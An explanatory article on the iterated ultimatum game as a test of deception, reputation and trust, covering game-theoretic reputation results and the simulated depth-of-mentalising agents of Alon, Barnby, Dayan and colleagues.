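# The iterated ultimatum game as a test of deception and trust between learning agents

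## The game and the questions it is used to ask

The iterated ultimatum game is a bargaining game in which two players repeatedly divide a sum of money. In each round, one player, the proposer, offers the other, the responder, a share of the sum. If the responder accepts, they split the money as proposed. If the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. The economists Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze introduced the single-round game in 1982, according to EconPort's teaching page *Ultimatum Game*. Repetition lets each player form an opinion of the other and try to change the other's opinion of them. Researchers can therefore use the game to study deception, and to ask when a responder earns more by accepting whatever is offered and when by refusing it.

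Nitay Alon, Joseph Barnby, Peter Dayan and their co-workers, who come from computer science, psychology and computational neuroscience, have run three main studies of this kind. They simulate players who reason about each other to different depths ("what you think I think", and so on), and they call the number of layers a player's depth of mentalising. *Between prudence and paranoia* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023, workshop paper) reports that deep reasoning makes both deception and sensible suspicion possible, and that too much of it leaves the player who does it worse off. *(Mal)adaptive Mentalizing in the Cognitive Hierarchy, and Its Link to Paranoia* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2024, *Computational Psychiatry*) extends the simulations and offers them as a possible mechanism behind paranoid thinking. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, February 2026, *Journal of Artificial Intelligence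 Research*, or JAIR) gives the weaker reasoner a way to notice that something is wrong and retaliate. (ℵ is the Hebrew letter aleph, and IPOMDP is the mathematical framework in which the players plan.) The papers call the proposer the "sender" and the responder the "receiver".

### One round and twelve

In a round with 1 unit of money, the proposer might offer the responder 0.3. If the responder accepts, the responder gets 0.3 and the proposer keeps 0.7. If the responder rejects the offer, both get 0. There is no counter-offer or second try at the same unit.

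In the version that Alon and colleagues used in 2026, the same two players play twelve rounds in fixed roles. The proposer gets a new unit each round and can offer any multiple of 0.1 from 0 to 1. Both players see every offer and answer, and neither can leave the game early. A rejection destroys that round's unit, so together the players earn one unit for each accepted offer, up to 12. In their 2024 paper, Alon and colleagues explain that they chose the number of rounds to give the players time to gather enough evidence about each other. The 2023 pilot had ten rounds and gave similar results.

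The standard prediction for a single round comes from backward induction, which starts with the last move. A responder who cares only about money will accept any positive offer, such as 0.1, because rejecting it leaves them with nothing. A proposer who also cares only about money can work this out in advance, and so offers as little as possible. *Learning to Be Imperfect*, a 1995 paper on the game, gives the textbook result that the responder plans to accept any offer and the proposer offers nothing. If offers move in steps, the proposer may have to offer one step above zero, because a responder offered exactly zero has no reason to accept. Real people, however, often reject low offers.

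Yudkowsky (2016), in *Ultimatum Game*, disputes the argument that a responder who cares only about money should accept any offer. That argument treats the offer as fixed, but if the proposer can predict the responder's answer, the responder's policy helps determine the offer, and a policy of accepting anything invites the worst one. For a $10 split with a fair share of $5, Yudkowsky informally suggests that the responder accept lower offers only some of the time, so that the proposer never gains by offering less than $5. The responder would accept an offer of $4 with a probability of about 83%, which leaves the proposer expecting just under $5. Yudkowsky grants that nobody has derived a formal solution for two such players. The argument also depends heavily on the proposer being able to predict the responder's policy before making the offer, which strangers who meet once usually cannot do.

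Over twelve rounds the proposer doesn't need that insight, because it can see the responder's past answers. Suppose a proposer would keep offering 0.1 as long as the responder accepts, but would raise its offer to 0.5 after four refusals. A responder who accepts everything ends with 1.2 units, while one who refuses four times and then accepts 0.5 in the remaining eight rounds ends with 4. Even if it took nine refusals to get the higher offer, the responder would end with 1.5 units, slightly more than by always accepting. Refusing an acceptable offer to get better ones later is called *strategic rejection*.

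Strategic rejection only works if the proposer either reacts to refusals by habit or is unsure what kind of responder it faces. Repetition alone is not enough. In round 12 there is no later offer to improve, so a responder who cares only about money accepts any offer. If both players know this, the answer in round 11 can't influence round 12, so the responder accepts any offer in round 11 too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round. Against a *random proposer*, which draws its offers uniformly regardless of the responder's answers, each refusal loses that round's money without improving later offers.

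### Two neighbouring games

The players share an interest in reaching an agreement, since both lose if they fail, but they have opposing interests in how to divide the total, since every tenth that goes to one comes from the other. Games with this structure are called *mixed-motive* games. In zero-sum games such as chess, by contrast, one side's gain is always the other's loss, so the players have nothing to agree about.

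Alon and colleagues explain the term "mixed-motive game" with the best-known example, the prisoner's dilemma. Each player either cooperates or defects. Both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but a player does best by defecting on a partner who cooperates. With commonly used payoffs, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the partner gets 0.

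In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who punishes defection by defecting also scores higher in that round than by cooperating. In the ultimatum game, a responder who punishes a low offer by refusing it always gives up the amount offered. Refusing 0.1 means the responder loses 0.1 and the proposer loses 0.9, whereas refusing 0.5 means each loses 0.5. The lower the offer, the less the responder loses by refusing it and the more the proposer loses. The games also differ in how unequal outcomes affect the total. With the payoffs above, one-sided defection reduces the total from 6 points to 5, but an accepted offer of 0.1 distributes the same whole unit as an even split. The number of agreements therefore doesn't show whether one player is being exploited.

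The investment game, or "trust game", is closer to what most people mean by trust. Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe (1995), in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, designed it to rule out reputation, binding promises and threats of punishment as explanations for what people did. Trust in this game is the amount of money the first player sends before knowing what the second will do. In an example from EconPort (2006), both players start with $10, and the first sends all of it to the second. The money triples on the way, so the second player now holds $40 and may return any amount, including nothing. The first player loses nothing if at least $10 comes back, and loses the full $10 if nothing does.

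The same amounts can also be used to measure distrust. *A Model of Risk and Mental State Shifts during Social Interaction* (2017) reports simulations of a repeated investment game between players whose depth of mentalising differed by one level. When the player receiving the money reasoned more deeply, it exploited the investor. When the investor reasoned more deeply, it recognised the trick and invested less. Researchers have since had language models play the investor for ten rounds, as in *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT* (2025), again using the amount sent as the measure.

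The responder in the ultimatum game hands over nothing, so accepting an offer of 0.1 can't leave the responder poorer than before the round. The responder's only means of influence is the threat of punishment, which Berg and colleagues deliberately removed from their experiment.

### Beliefs, values and noise

A simulated player's "belief" is a list of probabilities, one for each *type* of partner that it can represent. A type is a set of hidden characteristics. The simplest responder in these studies assigns probabilities to a random proposer and two versions of a *threshold proposer*. A threshold proposer aims to keep at least a fixed share, and it offers less after an acceptance and more after a rejection.

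After each move, the player revises the list by Bayesian updating, which means multiplying the old probability of each type by the probability that this type would have made the move, then rescaling the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose a responder considers only one random and one threshold proposer, and starts at 50% for each. The opening offer is 0.4. A random proposer makes each of the eleven possible offers about 9% of the time, and suppose a threshold proposer opens with 0.4 only 1% of the time. The responder should now put about 90% on "random". This reasoning is correct, but a deceiver can exploit it, because anyone who knows the updating rule can work out which offer will produce which belief.

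Next comes expected future reward. A player values a move by what it brings now plus what it will probably bring later, averaged over the partner's possible types. Say two rounds are left and the offer is 0.2. A threshold proposer would offer 0.1 next if the responder accepts and 0.4 if the responder rejects. A random proposer's next offer averages 0.5 either way. Write *p* for the responder's probability that it faces the threshold proposer. Then

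- accepting is worth 0.2 + 0.1*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*);
- rejecting is worth 0.4*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*).

The random proposer's part cancels out, so rejecting is better only if 0.3*p* is greater than 0.2, or *p* is greater than two thirds. A responder who is 60% sure that refusal would work should still accept. The best response to the same offer from the same proposer depends on what the responder believes, which is why a proposer might want to manipulate that belief.

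The players are also designed to make mistakes. *Choice noise* (called the softmax temperature in the papers) sets how often a player picks an option other than the one it values most. Mistakes are rarer when the options differ more in value. If two options differ in value by 0.1, a player picks the better one about 73% of the time at the 2026 paper's setting of 0.1, and practically always at the 2024 paper's main setting of 0.01. Noise matters for deception because a partner's odd move might be a mistake, and a careful observer has to allow for that.

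In these three studies, "learning" means updating beliefs. A player starts each game with the rules and a fixed list of possible partners built in, updates its probabilities as it watches what happens, and plans accordingly. Nothing carries over to the next game. Other researchers use "learning" to mean training, in which an algorithm plays many games and gradually adjusts its *policy*, the rule that turns a situation into a move, to favour whatever has earned more. The two senses are easy to confuse. In *Theory of Mind in Partially Observed, Mixed-Motive Games*, a 2026 summary of his own research, Alon writes of agents that "learn to manipulate others", although his simulated deceivers find their tricks by planning against a model of the victim, not by trial and error. In the 2026 JAIR paper, Alon and colleagues make a related distinction between their work, in which one agent influences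 another through the other's beliefs, and an earlier method in which one agent shapes another's behaviour more directly.

A trained responder that keeps losing to a trick may learn a better policy over thousands of games. A belief-updating responder can't recover if its list of possible opponent types omits the true one, because however many games it observes, it will only shift its confidence among the wrong types.

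### Reputation, deception, exploitation and trust

A player's *reputation* is what a partner or onlooker believes about its type, based on its past moves. In the simulations, this is a number one can plot round by round, such as the probability the responder assigns to the proposer being random.

*Deception* has a stricter definition. Alon and colleagues formalise the usual idea, deliberately causing a false belief for an ulterior motive, as four conditions. The deceptive policy must earn the deceiver at least as much as any other policy. For some stretch of the game, the victim must consider a wrong type at least as probable as the deceiver's true one. The false belief must lead the victim to act against its own interest. The deceiver must also reason more deeply than the victim, so that the victim cannot recognise the deception. "Deliberate" here means that the deceiver takes the false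 belief into account when planning and expects to gain from it, with or without malice. The usual method is *masquerade*, acting like another type so that the partner infers the wrong one.

By this definition, Alon and colleagues also count a responder's strategic rejection as deceptive, because the responder rejects money it would benefit from and so gets the proposer to raise its offers. This stretches the term somewhat, since the threshold proposer doesn't model other agents and only narrows the range of offers it will consider. The paper itself puts the proposer's "false beliefs" in quotation marks.

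*Exploitation* is gaining at the partner's expense because the partner holds a false or incomplete model. A small share is not enough to show it, since a fully informed responder might accept 0.1 in the last round. Alon and colleagues estimate the harm by comparing what the responder received with what it expected given its beliefs. A persistent shortfall is much better evidence than a shortfall in a single round, which may be bad luck, since a truly random proposer also makes low offers.

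No variable in these simulations measures *trust*, so when the 2023 abstract describes over-suspicious agents as "losing trust and reward", the loss of trust, unlike the loss of reward, is an interpretation. The most natural sign of trust is that a responder accepts offers without testing or punishing the proposer, but acceptance can have other causes. A responder may accept 0.2 because it thinks the proposer has reached its limit, because it thinks the proposer is random and can't be influenced, because the game is about to end, or because choice noise made it slip. Only the first of these looks much like trust, and the second is closer to resignation. In a simulation, researchers can inspect the responder's beliefs to see which it was, but with a human responder they have to infer it from the pattern of answers.

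## What theory says about reputation in repeated bargaining

A threat to refuse low offers helps the responder only if the proposer expects the responder to carry it out. Whether that expectation is reasonable depends on when the game ends and on what the players know about each other.

### Threats in a game with no fixed end

Suppose each round has a 90% chance of being followed by another, so on average there are nine more rounds to come. The proposer offers 0.5 each time, and the responder refuses anything less. If the responder ever accepts a lower offer, the proposer offers 0.1 from then on, and the responder accepts it.

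If the proposer offers 0.4, a responder who refuses gives up 0.4 but keeps the nine later offers at 0.5, worth 4.5 in total. A responder who accepts gets 0.4 and then nine offers of 0.1, for a total of 1.3. Refusing is much better, so the threat is believable, and a proposer who believes it does best to offer 0.5. Neither player can gain by changing plans alone, so the two plans form a *Nash equilibrium*.

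The same reasoning supports other splits. If the responder demands 0.9, refusing 0.8 is worth 8.1 to the responder and accepting it is worth 1.7, and the proposer would rather keep 0.1 per round than nothing. If the responder demands only 0.2, refusing 0.1 is worth 1.8 and accepting it is worth 1.0. Any split that gives the responder between 0.1 and 0.9 can last, as long as the players expect at least one more round on average.

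Game theorists call results of this kind *folk theorems*. Manea's MIT lecture slides, *Reputation*, give a version for a patient player who meets a series of opponents that each play once. If everyone knows the game, the patient player can get any payoff above a certain minimum. So a folk theorem shows that refusing offers can benefit the responder, but it doesn't predict how much the responder will get.

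### Why a known last round undoes the threat

If two selfish players know that the game ends after twelve rounds, the responder can't credibly threaten to refuse low offers. A refusal in the last round can't win a better offer later, so the responder accepts a low offer there. A refusal in the eleventh round then can't improve the last offer, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. The responder ends with 1.2 units instead of the 6 it could have won with a credible threat.

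The economist Reinhard Selten made this argument about a chain store that faces a new rival in one town after another. The chain won't start a price war in the last town, because it has no rivals left to scare off. It therefore has no reason to fight in the town before that, and so on back to the first, even though common sense suggests fighting the first few rivals to deter the rest. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, point out that, oddly, even if the chain has fought every rival so far, the next one still predicts that it will give way. In bargaining terms, a responder could refuse ten low offers in a row and the proposer would still be certain that the eleventh would be accepted.

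Milgrom and Roberts trace this certainty to *common knowledge*, the very strong assumption that each player knows the other is selfish, knows that the other knows this, and so on without limit. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, credit Milgrom with observing that reputation can matter again even when every rival knows that fighting costs the chain money, provided the rivals are unsure whether the others know it too.

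### A small chance of stubbornness

Kreps and Wilson relaxed the assumption by letting the rivals put a small probability on the chain being a type that enjoys fighting. They kept everything else in Selten's game the same, including the known last round.

Kreps and Wilson's model closely fits bargaining in which the proposer can offer only 0.5 or 0.1. An offer of 0.1 corresponds to a rival entering the market, and refusing it corresponds to a price war. The payoffs match the model's after rescaling, as long as the responder always accepts 0.5. Kreps and Wilson note that their analysis doesn't change if the same rival comes back every time, so it can describe a single pair of players.

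Suppose the proposer thinks there is a 10% chance that the responder is stubborn and always refuses an offer of 0.1, and a 90% chance that the responder is selfish. Over twelve rounds, the equilibrium is as follows.

- Accepting 0.1 even once proves that the responder is selfish. The game then unravels, and the proposer offers 0.1 in every remaining round.
- In round 1, a selfish responder would therefore refuse 0.1. Refusing costs 0.1, while accepting would cost 0.4 in each of the next nine rounds.
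- The proposer can work this out, so it offers 0.5. The same happens in every round up to the tenth.
- In round 11, too little of the game remains to protect, and the proposer tries 0.1. A selfish responder usually accepts but refuses about 14% of the time.
- If the responder does refuse, the proposer's estimate that it is stubborn rises from 10% to 44%. At that point the proposer is indifferent between its two offers in round 12, and it offers 0.5 a quarter of the time.

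The selfish responder expects 5.2 units from this game, against 1.2 if the proposer is sure of its selfishness. Kreps and Wilson's formulas give these results for smaller doubts:

| Chance that the responder is stubborn | Opening rounds in which the proposer is certain to offer 0.5 | Expected total for a selfish responder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 1 in 100 | 7 | 4.0 |
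| 1 in 10 | 10 | 5.2 |

If the proposer's initial doubt is ten times smaller, the responder loses only three even offers. A low offer brings the proposer 0.9 if the responder accepts, so it beats a safe 0.5 only if the chance of refusal is below 4/9. Each time the responder refuses such an offer, Bayesian updating multiplies the probability that the responder is stubborn by at least 9/4. This can't happen many times before the probability reaches 100%, so the proposer can't make many such tests. In a very long game, the selfish responder averages close to 0.5 per round for any positive doubt, and 0.1 if the doubt is exactly zero.

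In the first ten rounds of the example, the responder accepts every offer and the proposer learns nothing, so its estimate stays at 10%. The reputation works because both players know what would happen if the proposer tested it. An observer who saw only ten even offers and ten acceptances might think the players trusted each other, when the proposer was making even offers because of the threat of refusal.

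Kreps and Wilson's result doesn't require much patience from the responder. With these payoffs, the responder has to value the next round more than a fifth as much as the present one. To rule out other equilibria, they also assume that a refusal never makes the responder look softer, which seems reasonable.

It matters more that the proposer is uncertain about the responder, while the responder knows exactly what the proposer wants. Kreps and Wilson also consider a game in which either side might be the tough type. Two weak players may then fight for a while, each hoping the other gives in first, even though both are almost sure to lose in the short run. So a responder can't count on a quick reward for refusing low offers if the proposer also has a reputation to protect.

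### Types that follow a rule

Milgrom and Roberts reached similar conclusions by giving rivals a different kind of doubt about the established firm. In their model, the firm always loses money by fighting and never enjoys it, but its rivals think there is a small chance that it follows a fixed rule, such as always fighting or always giving way, without weighing the costs.

Their firms also differ in how much a price war costs them, and the rivals differ in how good their alternatives to entering are. Some rivals would enter even if they were certain to face a price war, so a reputation can't deter all of them. A firm gains from building a reputation only if a fight costs less than the discounted value of keeping later rivals out. A firm that would fight with a few markets left would also fight with more left, so firms act tough early in the game. As the chance that a firm is a rule-follower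 shrinks towards zero, fights become very rare, but the threat of one still deters rivals.

Weinstein and Yildiz, in *Reputation without commitment in finitely repeated games*, show that it makes little difference whether the stubborn type has unusual tastes or follows a rule, because one can recast any finitely repeated game with rule-following types as a game in which players are merely unsure of each other's payoffs.

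However, the result depends heavily on which type the model assumes. Schmidt (1992), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Characterization in Repeated Games with Conflicting Interests*, recounts Fudenberg and Maskin's result that, if the game is long and the players are patient, any outcome that gives both players more than their guaranteed minimum can be supported by a small probability of some "crazy" type. A model with a stubborn responder who demands 0.5 gives even splits, but a different type would give a different result, so the theory explains very little if the theorist is free to choose the type.

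### One patient player, or two

Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, consider a long-lived player who meets a series of opponents, each of whom plays once and knows the history. Suppose the opponents give positive probability to the type that this player would most like to be taken for. If the player is patient enough, its payoff in every Nash equilibrium comes close to what it could get by publicly committing to that type's behaviour. Schmidt stresses that this holds whatever other types the opponents consider possible.

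The proof limits how often a refusal can surprise proposers, much as in the twelve-round example. Suppose a responder has a 1% chance of being stubborn and meets a new proposer every round. A proposer offers 0.1 only if it thinks the chance of refusal is at most 4/9. If the responder refuses, the probability that it is stubborn rises by a factor of at least 9/4. Five such refusals raise it from 1% to at least 58%. A sixth would push it above 100%, so at most five proposers can offer 0.1 and be refused. For a responder with hundreds of rounds to come, five lost rounds hardly matter.

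The argument fits games in which both sides move at once better than it fits the ultimatum game. Levine and Fudenberg warn that the result needs changing when players take turns, because different strategies can produce the same observed moves. A proposer sees only the response to the offer it made. If the responder refuses 0.1, the proposer can't tell whether the responder would have accepted 0.2 or refused even 0.5. With eleven possible offers, the responder may have to refuse several of them repeatedly before the proposer learns how much the responder demands.

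Another problem is that a proposer who stays for the whole game may be patient too. It might keep making low offers that it expects the responder to refuse, because learning the responder's type could help it later. In the published version of the paper, Schmidt (1993) shows that a patient player can still secure the benefits of a reputation in games of *conflicting interests*, where the behaviour that player would most like to commit to leaves its opponent with no more than the opponent's guaranteed minimum. The 1992 version adds that the player must be sufficiently patient relative to its opponent, and that the result fails in general without conflicting interests. If both players are patient and each might be stubborn, reputation benefits whichever is much more patient or much more likely to be stubborn.

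The ultimatum game meets Schmidt's condition only roughly, and only for a greedy responder. The responder can hold the proposer's payoff to zero by refusing everything. Committing to refuse anything below 0.9 leaves the proposer 0.1, close to that minimum, but committing to refuse anything below 0.5 leaves the proposer half. Schmidt's theorem therefore does not guarantee that imitating a fair but firm responder will work against one patient proposer. Kreps and Wilson's example still produces even splits because the proposer considers only one stubborn type and has only two offers to choose from.

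An MIT lecture on reputation effects mentions a related result for two-person bargaining. If only one bargainer might be tough, that bargainer does as well as one known to be tough.

### Looking immovable and looking random

In all these models, a player gains by imitating a stubborn type. When a responder does this, its threat to refuse becomes credible, and the proposer learns that only a good offer will succeed. In the simulations of Alon and colleagues, a deceptive proposer instead imitates a random one, so the responder concludes that its response makes no difference and makes no threat to refuse.

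The two disguises also lose money in different ways. A responder who wants to look stubborn has to turn down money whenever the proposer tests it, and accepting 0.1 even once shows that it isn't stubborn. A proposer who wants to look random has to be generous now and then, because truly random offers average 0.5. No single offer can expose it, since a random proposer makes every offer some of the time. But a random proposer would make four offers in a row of 0.2 or less only about once in 180 tries, so a long run of low offers ought to make the responder suspicious.

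Kreps and Wilson's proposer knows that selfish responders imitate stubborn ones and correctly allows for this, so it isn't fooled in the way that a simulated victim is. Its offers of 0.5 are the best it can do. Under Alon and colleagues' definition, the imitation isn't deception, because the imitator doesn't reason more deeply than its partner. A responder who has never considered that a proposer might be faking randomness is in a worse position. The reputation theorems also explain why the choice of disguise depends on the partner. They all require the partner to initially assign the imitated type a positive probability, because Bayesian updating can't raise a probability of zero.

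### Reputation without reasoning

Nowak, Page and Sigmund (2000), in *Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game*, asked whether a similar effect could arise among players who don't reason at all. In their model, each player has a fixed strategy, which consists of the share it offers as proposer and the smallest share it accepts as responder. Players meet in random pairs and take both roles equally often. Higher-earning strategies spread through the population, either because others copy them or because successful players have more offspring.

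They begin with a simplified version that has only a high and a low offer, say 0.4 and 0.1. "Reasonable" players offer 0.1 and accept anything. "Fair" players offer 0.4 and refuse 0.1. There are also players who offer 0.4 but would accept 0.1, whom one might call undemanding. (Players who offer 0.1 but refuse it themselves die out.)

Suppose first that proposers know nothing about the responder. Reasonable players can then take over from fair ones only if they make up more than 60% of a mixed population of the two. But as long as everyone offers 0.4, nobody finds out that undemanding players would take less, so they earn exactly as much as fair players and their numbers drift up and down by chance. Once there are enough of them, low offers become profitable and reasonable players spread, until everybody offers little and accepts little.

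Now suppose that proposers sometimes discover that a responder accepts low offers, and that those who would normally offer 0.4 then offer 0.35 on average. Undemanding players now earn less than fair ones, so selection removes them. Either the fair or the reasonable strategy can take over, depending on how common each is at the start, but the reasonable one must now start with more than 65% of the population. With random disturbances such as mutation, the fair strategy wins in the long run. Nowak and colleagues find that even a very small reduction in the offer is enough for this result.

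They then simulated a population of 100 players with the full range of offers, each playing about 50 games in each role per generation. A proposer offered the smaller of its usual share and the lowest amount it knew the responder had accepted. One time in ten it offered a little less than its usual share, to test whether the responder would take it. When no information about past games spread, offers and demands both fell close to zero. As more players learned of each accepted offer, both rose towards one half, with demands slightly below offers. This didn't require the same two players to meet twice, because a responder who accepted a low offer could then get lower offers from other proposers who heard about it.

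The even split depends partly on Nowak and colleagues' assumption that no player demands more as responder than they would keep as proposer. They acknowledge in a note that without this restriction, proposers who know the responder's exact minimum would end up having to offer almost everything. Information in this model moves bargaining power from the proposer to the responder, and the restriction stops that shift at an even split. This agrees with the other theories, in which a reputation for refusing can support a greedy demand as easily as a fair one.

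Rand, Tarnita and colleagues later argued, in *Evolution of fairness in the one-shot anonymous Ultimatum Game*, that fairness can evolve without reputation, even among strangers who meet only once. The simulations by Nowak and colleagues had hinted at this, since offers never fell quite to zero even without information. Mutation kept producing a few players who refused low offers, so players did better by offering slightly more than the minimum.

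In *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026) object to the assumption that people copy whoever earns most. They cite experiments in which imitation accounts for only about 62% of strategic choices. Other experiments suggest that people often respond to what others do rather than to what others earn, which is usually harder to see. Zheng and colleagues prefer models in which each player learns by trial and error from its own payoffs.

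## How the simulated players are built

Each player that Alon and colleagues simulate works out its moves from a payoff rule, a rule for choosing between moves and, except in the simplest players, a model of its partner. The players don't copy successful neighbours or learn by trial and error. The random and threshold proposers model nobody and have a depth of −1, written DoM(−1). The DoM(0) responder models those proposers, the DoM(1) proposer models that responder, and the DoM(2) responder models the DoM(1) proposer. Proposers therefore always have odd depths and responders even ones.

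### Payoffs, thresholds and slips

If the responder accepts an offer *a*, the payoffs are

- for the proposer, 1 − *a* − the proposer's threshold;
- for the responder, *a* − the responder's threshold.

If the responder rejects the offer, both payoffs are zero.

These payoffs measure what an agreement is worth to a player, not the money it brings. Suppose a proposer with a threshold of 0.5 offers 0.3 and the responder accepts. The proposer keeps 0.7 of the unit, but its payoff is only 0.2, the excess over its threshold. An accepted offer of 0.5 would give it a payoff of zero and a higher one would give it a loss, so its threshold caps its offer at 0.5. A threshold of 0.1 would cap the offer at 0.9.

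In the 2024 study, some responders have a threshold of 0 and others a threshold of 0.35. A responder with a threshold of 0.35 counts an offer of 0.3 as a loss of 0.05, so it prefers to refuse 0.3 even in the last round, when refusing can't gain it anything. Some refusals in these simulations are therefore not strategic. The responders in the 2026 study have no threshold and value only the money. Alon and colleagues left out another common kind of payoff, in which players dislike unequal splits as such, in order to isolate the effect of depth.

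Players sometimes slip. They choose by the softmax rule,

*P*(*x*) = exp(*Q*(*x*)/*T*) / Σ exp(*Q*(*y*)/*T*),

where *Q*(*x*) is the value that the player puts on option *x*, *T* is the choice noise, and the sum runs over all the player's options. Take the responder with a threshold of 0.35 who gets an offer of 0.3 in the last round. Accepting is worth −0.05 and refusing is worth 0. At a noise of 0.01, the responder accepts by mistake 0.7% of the time. At a noise of 1.0 it accepts 49% of the time, which is practically a coin toss.

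For players who look ahead, *Q* includes later payoffs. In the 2024 study, a payoff loses 1% of its value for each round of delay, so a payoff in round 12 counts about 90% as much as the same payoff in round 1. These players plan as if they will always make their best move later, although softmax sometimes picks another. Alon and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch in the 2026 paper. The mismatch hardly matters at a noise of 0.01, but at 1.0 the players overestimate how well they will play.

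### Proposers that model nobody

While the random proposer simply draws its offers uniformly, the threshold proposer keeps a lower bound *L* and an upper bound *U* on the offers it will consider, starting at 0 and 1. Write *r* = 1 if the responder accepted the last offer *a* and *r* = 0 if it refused. The new bounds are

- *L*(new) = *L* × *r* + *a* × (1 − *r*);
- *U*(new) = *U* × (1 − *r*) + *a* × *r*.

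A rejection raises the lower bound *L* to the refused offer, and an acceptance lowers the upper bound *U* to the accepted one. The proposer then considers every offer above *L*, up to and including *U*. It values each offer by the payoff that offer would bring if accepted in that round, and picks one by softmax. It doesn't plan for later rounds or infer why the responder accepted or refused.

Here are four rounds with a threshold of 0.5. The offer in round 2 is the kind of slip that happens about 9% of the time when the noise is 0.1.

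| Round | Offers considered | Offer | Answer | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 to 1 | 0.1 | Refuse | Lower bound rises to 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.2 to 1 | 0.4 | Accept | Upper bound falls to 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.2 | Refuse | Lower bound rises to 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.3 to 0.4 | 0.3 | Accept | Upper bound falls to 0.3 |

Only 0.3 is left after round 4, so the proposer keeps offering it. A responder who accepts it for the remaining eight rounds ends with 3.1 units. (If the responder refused 0.3 in round 5, the proposer would have no offers left to consider, a case that the equations don't provide for.)

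Neither bound ever moves back, so the first acceptance sets a permanent ceiling on offers. By accepting 0.4 in round 2, the responder gave up any chance of being offered 0.5. With a proposer that didn't slip, refusing everything below 0.5 would have earned it 4 units, as in the earlier twelve-round example. Against this proposer, a responder should make all its refusals before it accepts anything. A human proposer might well raise an offer again if the responder started refusing later in the game, but this one can't.

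The threshold barely affects the early offers because it lowers the value of every offer by the same amount, and softmax depends only on differences in value. Proposers with thresholds of 0.1 and 0.5 therefore behave alike until the offers reach 0.5, at which point only the one with the lower threshold continues.

Anyone rebuilding this proposer has to decide whether it can repeat a refused offer and when it stops updating. In the 2024 paper, the range of offers includes the lower bound. Taken literally, this would let the proposer repeat an offer that the responder has just refused, although Alon and colleagues describe it as raising its offer. The 2026 paper excludes the refused offer. It also has the proposer stop updating, and offer a split worth nothing to itself, once the lower bound reaches its threshold. That works for a threshold of 0.5, but with a threshold of 0.1 the proposer would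 jump to an offer of 0.9 after a single refusal of 0.1. Alon and colleagues presumably mean that the proposer stops once the offer reaches 1 minus the threshold.

### The DoM(0) responder

The DoM(0) responder has three types on its list: a random proposer, a threshold proposer that wants at least 0.1, and one that wants at least 0.5. It starts with a probability of one third for each. In symbols, its Bayesian update after each offer is

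*b*(new)(θ) = *P*(*a* | θ, *h*) × *b*(θ) / *Z*.

Here θ is a type, *b*(θ) is the probability the responder assigns to it, and *P*(*a* | θ, *h*) is the chance that this type would offer *a* after the earlier offers and answers *h*. *Z* is the sum of *P*(*a* | θ, *h*) × *b*(θ) over all three types.

The responder computes *P*(*a* | θ, *h*) by running the proposer's own rule. At the 2026 study's noise of 0.1, a threshold proposer opens with 0.1 about 63% of the time, and a random proposer does so 9% of the time. An opening offer of 0.1 therefore lowers the responder's probability for "random" from 33% to 7%. If the responder refuses and the next offer is 0.2, that probability falls to 1%, and the two threshold types stand at 49.5% each. The responder can't tell these two types apart until it has refused 0.5.

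Higher opening offers instead suggest that the proposer is random. The responder puts the probability of a random proposer at 35% after an opening offer of 0.3 and at 80% after one of 0.5. These figures depend heavily on the noise. At the 2024 study's main setting of 0.01, threshold proposers almost never make errors, so an opening offer just one step above their lowest makes the responder 99.9% sure that the proposer is random.

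Computer scientists call this kind of inference *inverse reinforcement learning*. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from rewards and looks for behaviour that earns them. In the lecture slides *Mind Games*, Dayan describes the inverse problem as inferring what someone wants from what they do.

The responder then plans using a method called Expectimax. It simulates each possible continuation of the game, choosing the best option on its own turns and averaging over the possible offers on the proposer's turns, weighted by how likely it believes each offer is. It also updates its beliefs within these simulated games, so its plan accounts for what it will learn from later offers.

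### Players who model a modeller

The DoM(1) proposer has a threshold of 0.1 or 0.5, just like the simple threshold proposers, but it doesn't use their bounds. It values an offer by working through the responder's reasoning:

1. It takes its copy of the responder's beliefs and updates it as though the responder had just seen the offer.
2. It works out how a responder with these beliefs would value accepting and refusing.
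3. It applies the softmax rule to get the probability of each answer.
4. It does the same for the offers that it could make in later rounds.

At a noise of 0.1, opening with 0.5 instead of 0.1 lowers the proposer's payoff in that round by 0.4 if the responder would have accepted either offer. But it also leaves the responder 80% sure instead of 7% sure that the proposer is random, which affects the responder's later answers. In the 2026 paper, Alon and colleagues separate these effects mathematically. A change in the proposer's strategy has an immediate effect on its payoff in the present round and a gradual effect on its later payoffs, because the offer changes the responder's beliefs and therefore the responder's strategy.

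These formulas contain no instruction to deceive. The same calculation would lead the proposer to reveal its type if doing so earned it more. Alon and colleagues note that players with a shared goal have no reason to hide or falsify information.

The proposer tracks the responder's beliefs exactly, because both players know the starting probabilities and see the same moves. In the 2024 study, the proposer has to infer from the answers it gets whether the responder's threshold is 0 or 0.35. Refusing an offer of 0.3 suggests a threshold of 0.35, but a responder with a threshold of 0 might also refuse it in the hope of a better offer. The proposer therefore has to work out how likely each type of responder is to refuse at that point in the game.

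The DoM(2) responder also has three types of proposer on its list: a random proposer, and DoM(1) proposers with thresholds of 0.1 and 0.5. For each DoM(1) proposer, it simulates the whole calculation just described, including the DoM(0) responder that the proposer has in mind, so it can predict what an answer would lead the proposer to believe about the responder's threshold. It keeps the random proposer on the list because a DoM(1) proposer may pretend to be one. The list does not include the simple threshold proposers, which a DoM(0) responder knows well.

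### The interactive POMDP

The simulated players are built on a mathematical framework called the *interactive POMDP*, which Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi introduced in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (2005). A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, describes a single decision-maker who can't see everything that matters. The decision-maker keeps a probability for each possible state of its surroundings, updates these probabilities as it observes things, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward.

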